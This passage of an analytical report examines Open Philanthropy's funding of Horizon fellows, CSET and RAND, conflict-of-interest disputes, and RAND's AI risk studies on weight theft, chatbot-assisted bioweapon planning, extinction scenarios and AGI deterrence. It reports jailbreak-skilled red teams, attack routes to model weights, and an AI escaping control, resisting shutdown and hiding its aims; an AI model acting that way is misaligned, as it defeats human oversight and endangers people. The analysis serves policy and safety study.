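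Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon was independent of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. Tax filings provide part of the answer. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in one grant, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave $100,000. Together these sums match Horizon's entire revenue for 2022. If Horizon booked both that year, the two funders had supplied about 73 percent of all the money it had received by the end of 2023.

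Horizon has since broadened its funding, though it is hard to say how far. The filings for 2022 to 2024 record $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers, about 39 percent of it from Good Ventures. Nearly half came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage accounts through which other people give, so the filings do not identify the original donors of that money.

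| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55M over five years | Launch | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2020 | CNAS | $0.1M | Scharre's work on AI and security | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8M | General support | Good Ventures |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9M over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
| 2022 | 15 fellows and some hosts | $2.9M | First class of fellows | Open Philanthropy |
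| July 2022 | CNAS | $5.1M over three years | AI policy | Good Ventures |
| 2022 or 2023 | Horizon | $11.8M | Launch as a separate nonprofit | Grantable |
| After July 2022 | CNAS | $8.3M over three years | AI policy | Good Ventures |

By 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni. TechCongress (2026), an older programme that places technologists in Congress, started the year with 16 fellows. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the terms for Horizon's next class. Ordinary fellows will earn $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023. Junior fellows will earn $78,000 and can be placed only at think tanks. Horizon has also added senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience and will earn $190,000 or more. It has also added a rapid-response fellowship that places experienced people in the executive branch as quickly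 as possible.

Horizon also says that over 90 percent of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy or government, though some of them would probably have ended up in policy anyway. If the figure is roughly right, the fellowship serves a patient donor well, because the donor pays for a year or two and the government or a think tank pays for the rest of the career.

### Matheny's career and Buchanan's appointment

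Matheny has worked at most of these institutions. Before he founded CSET, he directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and in 2018 Congress appointed him to a national commission on AI. He led White House policy on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022. According to RAND's *Jason Matheny*, he took over RAND in July 2022. Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND nine months later.

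Open Philanthropy backed him both before and after his time at the White House. He already had standing in government when it first backed him, having run a federal research agency, so its support does not seem to have made his career. The support gave him the means to hire others.

In September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to choose some of the company's directors. A RAND spokesman told Politico that RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest in it. Still, he was helping to oversee an AI company while recommending rules for such companies to Congress. He left the trust that December, and Anthropic said he did so to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work.

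While he was at the White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had been on CSET's founding team and directed its work on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that lets staff of universities and nonprofits work temporarily in government while staying on their home institution's payroll. The government and the home institution can agree on how to split the cost. According to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it monthly.

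Because the government reimbursed Georgetown, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time at the White House. If Georgetown had paid instead, Open Philanthropy, on which CSET depended, might in effect have been supporting a White House official. The law allows that arrangement too, and outsiders may need a records request to find out who paid in a given case.

Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the new administration to keep such controls, and the Washington Examiner presents this as part of a pattern in which people with ties to tech interests pursue policies those interests like. Anthropic's support in 2025 is weak evidence of why Buchanan favoured the controls years earlier, and he had published a book on cybersecurity and relations between states before CSET existed. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and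 answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

A fair complaint about the appointment is that Matheny recruited from a small circle and from an institute he had founded. This can narrow the advice a White House receives even when everyone behaves properly. McNamara recruited in a similar way on a larger scale.

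### McNamara's recruits

When Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961, he wanted people who could tell him whether the armed services were spending their money well. He made RAND's Charles Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller. Alain Enthoven, a young RAND economist, came to run a new systems analysis office, and Henry Rowen also joined before returning to RAND as its president. Outsiders called the group the Whiz Kids, a name earlier used for McNamara and his colleagues at Ford.

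Hitch and his staff installed the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System. Until then, each service had received a share of the budget and largely decided how to spend it. The Air Force's bombers and the Navy's Polaris submarines both existed to deter a Soviet attack, but they were budgeted separately, and nobody had to ask how many of each the country needed. Hitch's staff grouped spending by purpose, so that all the long-range nuclear forces fell under one heading, and projected each programme's cost several years ahead. The defense secretary could then compare the alternatives by cost and effect, as RAND had been doing on paper for a decade.

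The system gave the analysts power that lasted beyond any single argument. A general who wanted a new bomber had to defend it in their terms, against a rival weapon from another service. The AI institutes have brought nothing comparable into government. A Horizon fellow brings knowledge of the technology to an office but works within its existing routines.

McNamara was also accountable for his recruits. He chose them, the government paid them, and Hitch needed the Senate's approval for his post. If the analysts gave bad advice, Congress could call McNamara in and ask why he had listened. Buchanan's appointment resembled these hires in that a senior official picked him for skills he had shown elsewhere and the government paid his salary.

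A Horizon fellow's host still chooses the fellow and supervises the work, but it chooses from a group that Horizon has already selected, and it pays nothing. The second difference may be the more important. A senator with money for one more adviser has to decide whether AI matters more than taxes or farming. If somebody else pays for the AI adviser, the senator doesn't have to make that choice, and the donor has influenced the choice of subject, as it did with its gifts to RAND.

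Fellows have far less authority than McNamara's people had. Hitch could change how the whole Pentagon asked for money, while a fellow's memo goes to a senior aide who may ignore it. Horizon exists because offices in Congress mostly cannot hire the people they want the way McNamara could. Zwetsloot says that government should have its own permanent experts and that he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary.

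### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington. He told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws or brief members on subjects where their backers might gain. He considered Horizon's fellowships a conflict of interest because Moskovitz then held a stake in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET and CNAS grants for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-person board in 2023, though Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company.

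David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more troubled by the use of Horizon to pay fellows, which he thought looked like an attempt to hide their connection to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC funding foreign-policy experts for congressional offices through a supposedly independent foundation. He wanted full disclosure of where such fellows came from.

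Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or steer fellows to particular offices. Horizon also refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when it was managing the money. He said it was misguided to think the foundation acted for financial gain. Both men pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for fellows in Congress.

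The denial about screening is only partly convincing. The 2021 call for the first class, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" among the qualities sought in applicants. (Longtermists give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future.) In a discussion at the time, the fellowship's account said that the programme differed from older ones partly in being especially enthusiastic about fellows who shared this outlook. Politico found similar language in an August 2022 document that also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview.

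Zwetsloot may well have described Horizon's practice correctly in 2023, since the language was gone from its website by then. Levine may also be right, because Zwetsloot's team selected the fellows. But sharing the donor's outlook did initially count in an applicant's favour, which raises the question of how much the first class shaped later ones. Horizon's tax filing, as reproduced by Civic Intelligence, mentions a conflict-of-interest policy for choosing applicants. That policy should keep selectors from favouring their friends, but the programme could still favour applicants with a particular point of view.

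The comparison with older fellowships is a stronger argument for Horizon. If Congress took Stretton's rule literally, a fellow paid by a scientific society could not work on research funding, and most such programmes would have to close. However, the older programmes are not entirely independent of Horizon. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

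Other donors have gone further than Horizon. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with large investments in AI, indirectly paid people working in the White House science office. One of them later became the office's chief of staff. The office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt's philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's statement of principles on AI, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using the same strategy.

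Skaggs's demand for disclosure would be easier to meet than Stretton's ban. Open Philanthropy published the names and hosts of all 15 fellows in the first class, which suggests that it was not trying to conceal them, and Horizon also lists its fellows on its website. Disclosure is now weakest for the money that reaches Horizon through intermediaries. A senator's aide can easily find out that a colleague is a Horizon fellow, but may not be able to find out who ultimately funds the fellowship.

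### Whether fellows steered policy

Open Philanthropy said that fellows in the Horizon program would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show at least two Horizon fellows in the room. Their presence is evidence of access, but showing influence would require identifying a clause, amendment or vote that would have been different without a fellow.

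Blumenthal's office is the most suspicious case. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI, his licensing plan matched something OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for, and his spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on it. But Altman had asked for licensing publicly that May, at a Senate hearing that Blumenthal chaired, so the senator did not need a fellow to tell him about the idea. The companies tied to Open Philanthropy also disagreed about licensing, since Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had come out against it in June. The best-documented attempt to persuade congressional staff to support licensing came from RAND's Jeff Alstott, who was not a Horizon fellow.

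The other offices described more routine work. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired that person full time. Offices have good reason to play down a fellow's role, since senators don't want to appear to speak for an adviser someone else pays, but nobody has produced a document that contradicts their accounts. Senator Ted Cruz took up the complaint in 2024, but about fellows in federal agencies rather than in Congress.

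Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, fears that a well-organised group focused on extinction will draw lawmakers away from the harms AI already does, such as bias and invasions of privacy. Venkatasubramanian adds that Congress may take up AI only once before it loses interest. If they are right, fellows could change policy without drafting any of it, by making lawmakers more familiar with one set of dangers than another. Some of the fellows' projects count against this concern. Zwetsloot mentions audits of AI tools for fairness and research on technology in Africa, and one fellow at the health department helped run the programme that sent out free COVID tests.

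Evidence of fellows' influence may be easier to find for the class that starts in 2027. Horizon expects its senior fellows to lead workstreams and advise senior decision-makers, which would bring them closer to the rank of McNamara's recruits while a nonprofit still pays them. A junior fellow's memo is usually lost in an office's files, but a historian could compare the decisions of someone who runs part of an agency's work with what the office was planning before the fellow arrived.

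## RAND's technical studies of AI risk

The analysts McNamara hired had made their names with studies, so RAND's studies of AI are the natural comparison to their work. Much of this research comes from the Global and Emerging Risks division, which started with two centers. Jeff Alstott directed the Technology and Security Policy Center, and the Meselson Center worked on biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND has since built the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) on the work of both.

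RAND lists eight research areas for CAST. Several are about AI itself, such as the computing power and electricity that frontier models need and how to protect the models from theft. Others are mainly about biology, including the early detection of outbreaks and "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger people, animals and plants. In another, staff are building AI analysts to do the center's own research at machine speed. RAND says that much of CAST's research is independently initiated and supported by donors, so in many cases no government client has requested it.

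CAST also runs Canary, a joint project with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. RAND's *Canary* says the project aims to understand the risks of new models before developers release them. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), RAND mainly studies how people could misuse a model, and METR tests how well a model can act on its own. The Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, backed Canary about a year before Open Philanthropy gave its $10 million. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) says the partners had already evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders can't test a company's unreleased model without its cooperation, so Canary depends on the companies it is meant to check for access and on donors for money, whereas early RAND depended on the Air Force for both money and information.

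### Protecting a model's weights

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. Anyone who copies the weights has more or less copied the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues, examines how to prevent this. RAND (2024) published it through the Meselson Center and paid for it with gifts. The paper cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would therefore avoid the cost of training, pay little to run the model, and escape the restrictions and monitoring that the company imposes on its customers.

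Nevo and his colleagues concentrated on model weights partly because other secrets are harder to keep. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, but the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file.

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for the government's national security agencies, six worked in the security industry, and the rest were independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published cases, the team compiled 38 ways to get at the weights. The methods range from guessing a password to bribing an employee or seizing the building with soldiers, and the team found real examples of the vast majority.

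Next the team defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and asked the experts how feasible each method was for each class. A score of 1 meant that a single operation was unlikely to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic security, and 5 meant that it was likely to. The experts commented on draft scores, and some later argued about them in workshops. If a method scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the team generally put the defense against it in the security level meant to stop that class. Each level also includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

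| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it demands, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everybody | Standard commercial security products, access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good practice applied everywhere, weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
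| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no outside devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection against teams that tailor an attack to one organisation |

SL3 requires more effort than SL2 and different assumptions about attackers. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker may work there or may have studied the system for longer than its developers did. SL4 uses the size of the weights as a defense. If the hardware lets data out only slowly, a thief who has got past every password still needs a long time to remove several terabytes, which gives the guards longer to notice.

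The upper levels rest on weaker evidence than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. They may well be right, but readers without a security clearance cannot check this. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the team based the scores on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an exact average. This seems reasonable, provided readers treat the scores as rough judgments.

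### Planning a biological attack with a chatbot

In a RAND experiment, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, would help a group plan a biological attack more than the internet already does. They used models from the summer of 2023, so the result, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, is now out of date. They defended studying the question by citing Herman Kahn on the importance of studying nuclear war.

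Twelve teams of three researchers each played one of four malicious groups: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region or a private military company. For each group, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed models. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an operational plan.

Four experts in biology and four in security separately scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. They then met for two days, when whoever had given a plan the lowest or highest score explained why, and finally scored the plans again. This is a version of the Delphi method that Matheny had mentioned to Schneider. The researchers then combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a viability score, √(B × O), which penalises a plan that scores very low on either. A plan that scores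 5 and 1 gets 2.2, compared with an ordinary average of 3.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was rated satisfactory. Mouton and his colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time.

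The data provide rather weak support for that conclusion. With so few teams, the experiment could detect only a difference of about one point, more than a quarter of the internet-only average. Detecting the observed difference of 0.22 points would have required a sample ten times as large. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario and then scored poorly. Had that scenario been excluded, the teams with models would have trailed by 0.56 points instead of 0.22. One of the models also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so the experiment partly measured the developer's safeguards rather than the model's knowledge.

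The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its tools. The researchers added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. The third team was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. The researchers attributed its success more to diligent reading of the scientific literature than to the model. But only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it behind a team that scored 5.11.

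The researchers also noted that, over about fifty years, terrorists used a biological weapon in 36 of the 209,706 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, or about 0.02 percent (the study gives 0.0001 percent, apparently by mistake). The median death toll was zero. If planning an attack is that hard, modest help from a chatbot might not show up in a plan's score.

Walsh (2024) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND had probably overstated its result. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but it had tested only whether the models help people plan one. Mouton and his colleagues are more careful in the study itself, where they write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" and call for continued testing as models improve.

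### RAND's more worried paper of 2025

Brent and McKelvey (2025), also writing for RAND, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They questioned three 2024 models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

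Much of Brent and McKelvey's argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people supposedly acquire only by working in a laboratory. They argue that words can convey more of the skill needed to make a virus than safety tests assume, so a chatbot that can only describe the steps could still be dangerous. As evidence, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses.

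The models were newer than those in the earlier study, but the two papers also addressed different questions. Mouton and his colleagues tested whether a team with a model does better than a team without one, while Brent and McKelvey checked whether a model's instructions are right. A model could easily give correct instructions and still make little difference if its user could have found them elsewhere. The dialogues had no comparison group, so they can't settle that point. The earlier study also covered the whole attack, including logistics, while the later one examined a single laboratory problem closely. Someone who knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer may also get more out of a model than a beginner would. Neither study had anyone do the laboratory work.

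Other researchers were divided. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone. It added that information is not enough to cause harm, since someone must also make and release an agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expressed more concern. It reported that models had improved substantially on tests of biological weapons expertise since May 2024, and that large-scale risks from near-future models were increasingly hard to rule out. It also noted that key evidence is confidential and that testing is often too dangerous to carry out, which helps explain why the disagreement has lasted.

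A trial in which people do laboratory work would test the role of tacit knowledge more directly. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which McKelvey co-wrote, describes such work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In July 2024, researchers there began assessing how much GPT-4o helps people with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive. If beginners with a model did much better at such tasks than beginners without one, part of the sceptics' case would fail. The models in all these studies are now old, so a reassuring result from any of them is weak evidence about the models people use today.

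RAND has meanwhile moved towards countermeasures. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that RAND held with the organisation Helena. Responding to growing concern about these threats, the participants listed countermeasures and outlined how to carry them out.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

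Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed a project on whether AI could cause human extinction. He describes the 2025 study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He doubted that forecasters' probability estimates were much use to policymakers. With an engineer and a mathematician, he set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

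Vermeer's team judged nuclear weapons the least likely of the three to cause extinction. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. The team thought disease was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could have them manufactured without being stopped.

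The team concluded that in every case the AI would need to do four things: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the society that maintained it had collapsed. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. He still rejects halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

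This is a sensible way to study something that has never happened, and it is more useful than another guess at the probability. It turns a vague fear into physical requirements that governments can monitor, such as the large-scale production of certain gases. But people can analyse only the threats they can think of, and those who worry most about superhuman AI expect it to think of others. The standard is also extremely demanding, since a nuclear war that killed most of humanity would not meet it.

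### Whether the findings follow the donor

Open Philanthropy is openly worried that AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, and it has called for research proposals on better tests for capabilities that could do so. If RAND were shaping its findings to suit this donor, its studies would probably report large dangers.

RAND's studies don't consistently fit the donor's presumed view. The 2024 biology study found no measurable danger, and Vermeer's study found that extinction would be very hard to bring about. Brent and McKelvey's paper fits that view much better, as does the weights study, which concludes that AI companies need to invest far more in security than they seem likely to.

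RAND paid for the biology study with gifts and its own operating income, and published the result in January 2024. Open Philanthropy then gave RAND another $13.5 million for AI work by the end of August. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy is a more tolerant patron than the Air Force was after the Polaris study, although the biology result probably hurt its interests less. The study found no danger and recommended more testing, which Open Philanthropy wants to fund.

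Four studies are too few to prove much, and their conclusions cannot show how RAND came to study these subjects. All four are about catastrophe or keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. None is about biased hiring software or invasions of privacy, the kind of harm that Raji fears lawmakers will neglect. Even a reassuring study of biological attacks keeps officials thinking about them. The weights study also assumes that some models are worth guarding. It says developers should consider the risks before making a model public, but a supporter of open models might have wanted a study of that decision first.

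In one report, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, a separate group, names Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn among its donors and says that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. This statement does not cover the choice of subjects, though the center adds that it initiated the research itself. Vermeer's account is some evidence that staff can start projects on their own. An outsider would need to know which proposals RAND turned down, and which ideas staff never proposed, to find out whether donors narrow the choice of subjects.

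Comparing findings also does not show whether a study's researchers, reviewers and funders share an outlook. Nevo and his colleagues thank Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder, among those who helped with the report's editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. One of the two peer reviewers they name worked at CNAS, whose AI work Open Philanthropy also funded. A knowledgeable reader can improve a study without biasing it, and the advice on passwords and locked data centers would probably be the same whoever funded the report. But a reviewer from the same circle is less likely to ask whether the subject deserves so much attention.

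### The bomber studies and the weights study

RAND's early bombing analysis, which covered 400,000 configurations, was harmed more by RAND's choice of question than by any sponsor. Its analysts used linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best use of limited resources, and some of the best computers of the time, but faster computers would have produced the same bad answer. Prasad and Schneider blame the failure on the "specification problem", meaning that the analysts optimised one quantity and got a result that was misleading about everything they had left out. For example, if analysts maximise damage per dollar without assigning a value to aircrews' lives, the resulting plan will sacrifice aircrews freely.

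*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), by Albert Wohlstetter's team, examined whether American bombers would survive long enough to take off. The Strategic Air Command, which flew the country's long-range nuclear bombers, had 32 bases across Europe and Asia. Its radar could not detect low-flying Soviet planes, so a surprise attack might destroy the bombers on the ground. The United States would then lose the threat of retaliation that was supposed to prevent such an attack. Wohlstetter recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, dispersed over several sites.

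LeMay, who by then commanded the bombers, feared losing authority to the rest of the Air Force. He proposed several alternatives, but none fully removed the weakness. Wohlstetter went around him to Defense Secretary Charles Wilson and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who accepted the recommendations in full, according to Prasad and Schneider. Wohlstetter also proposed that bombers on their way to a target should need confirmation at several checkpoints, so that a mistaken order could not start a war.

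Nevo's team took a similar approach in the weights study. They looked at a valuable asset from the attacker's side and found many ways in that its owners had not closed. They warn that strong protection against one kind of attack does nothing against the others, just as a bomber's speed was no use if it was destroyed on the runway. The AI problem is harder in one respect, because a general would notice that his bombers had gone, whereas a company whose weights have been stolen still has its own copy and may not know about the theft for years.

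The methods have less in common. Wohlstetter could use systems analysis to show the Air Force which basing plan was better. Nevo's team relied on expert scores and practical experience, and it leaves each company to decide which attackers it needs to stop. The team did not try to optimise a single number, so it avoided the mistake of the bombing analysis. But it acknowledges the risk that a company will work through the list for its chosen level and neglect weaknesses peculiar to its own systems.

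Wohlstetter presumably needed the Air Force's own information on its bases and radar. Nevo's team relied on conversations with officials and company security staff, who could share only some of the secrets they knew. Mouton and his colleagues used no secret information, and they stress that no participant needed a security clearance. As a result, outsiders can more easily read and criticise the newer work. Nevo could discuss the weights study publicly a few months after it appeared, in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). But analysts without direct access to secrets may miss the most important facts about a foreign intelligence service.

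The biggest difference is who could act on the results. When the weights study came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies that tied a model's security to how dangerous it was. Nevo's team thought these policies still lacked concrete security plans and offered the five levels as a rough blueprint. RAND cites the study in later work from CAST, which shows its standing inside RAND but not that anyone's security changed. A company can name a level in its policy long before reaching it, and the team says its benchmarks are not a compliance regime. LeMay had to give way because the secretary of defense outranked him. For the weights study to have a comparable effect on a reluctant company, a government would have to require one of the levels by law or contract.

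## RAND's strategy papers and war games on AGI

RAND wrote its study of model weights mainly for companies, but the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, another part of the Global and Emerging Risks division, writes for governments. The center continues Mitre and Predd's AGI initiative and studies how the United States should prepare for the technology. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, its work includes strategy, contingency planning and simulated crises. Of all RAND's AI research, the center's work most resembles that of the Cold War defense intellectuals, and its authors often borrow the earlier group's vocabulary.

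Several people behind this work came to AI from defense. Jim Mitre, who heads the division, spent more than a decade working on strategy and scenarios at the Defense Department, according to his biography in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Emma Borden, the center's associate director, held several Pentagon posts between 2021 and 2025, including principal director for Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia, according to RAND's *Emma Borden*. Michael Mazarr had long worked on national security. In a June 2026 RAND podcast, he recalled that RAND had brought him and several colleagues into AI about two and a half years earlier to add a strategist's view to the technical questions.

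The center also draws on outside scholars. James Fearon, a political scientist known for explaining why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off, contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the center have to find out how much of the theory that the first defense intellectuals invented for nuclear weapons, now more than sixty years old, applies to AGI.

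### Five hard problems

Mitre and Predd published their list of the problems AGI poses for national security in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators to imagine that an AI company had announced a model that could, at the touch of a button, do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He claimed only that AGI was plausible and that its consequences would be serious enough to plan for.

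The first problem is a "wonder weapon" that suddenly gives one country a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding weaknesses in computer networks that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to hit back with a cyberattack of its own. Nuclear strategists used "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate.

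The second is a slower shift in power. Mitre argues that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it. AGI could change whether forces are easier to hide or to find, or whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones. A country that reorganised its military around such changes might overtake the country that built AGI first.

The third problem is that a model could help people with no special training build dangerous weapons. It could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step and helping when something goes wrong. Mitre grants that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, but he thinks related technologies are making the building easier too.

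The fourth problem is that AGI might become an actor in its own right. A system that could program well might escape its developer's control, operate across the internet and resist attempts to turn it off. The fifth is instability on the way to AGI. A government that believes its rival is about to gain an overwhelming lead may take drastic action, even if the belief is wrong. During the Cold War, each superpower feared that the other might do this.

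Most of this list's reasoning about wonder weapons and instability comes from nuclear strategy, and the worry about nonexperts resembles the older worry about nuclear proliferation. The argument about slow shifts in power comes from research on how militaries adopt new technology. The fourth problem has no nuclear counterpart because warheads cannot form their own plans.

Mitre offered the list as a rubric for judging the Pentagon's next defense strategy. It suits that purpose well, because a strategy that prepared only for a race with China would leave two or three of the problems untouched. But the list does not rank the problems or include guidance for when they conflict. Mitre himself warned, in the talk summarised by NSI, that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, moving AI research into secret, heavily guarded laboratories might keep it from terrorists but persuade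 China that the United States was building a wonder weapon.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known attempt to turn nuclear deterrence into a strategy for AI came from outside RAND. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose to deter any state from trying to dominate others with it, under an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

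Their argument starts with a state that races to build superintelligence alone. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals may be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. Because the rivals lose either way, they have good reason to stop the project, by secretly sabotaging the model's training or physically damaging the data centers. A state that expects this response will not make the attempt. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, keeping the arrangement stable would require clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centers built away from cities.

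Within the month, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither could reliably know how far the other had progressed, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to block the strike, which gives both countries a reason to hurry. The two sides would grow more suspicious of each other, in what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

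The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker than the rest. A saboteur who corrupts one important training run does not need to bomb anything, and RAND's own weights study suggests that a leading state could get into most AI companies' systems. The objections about timing and intelligence are harder to answer. Sabotage that delays a project by a few months has to be repeated, and the victim learns from each attempt how to prevent the next.

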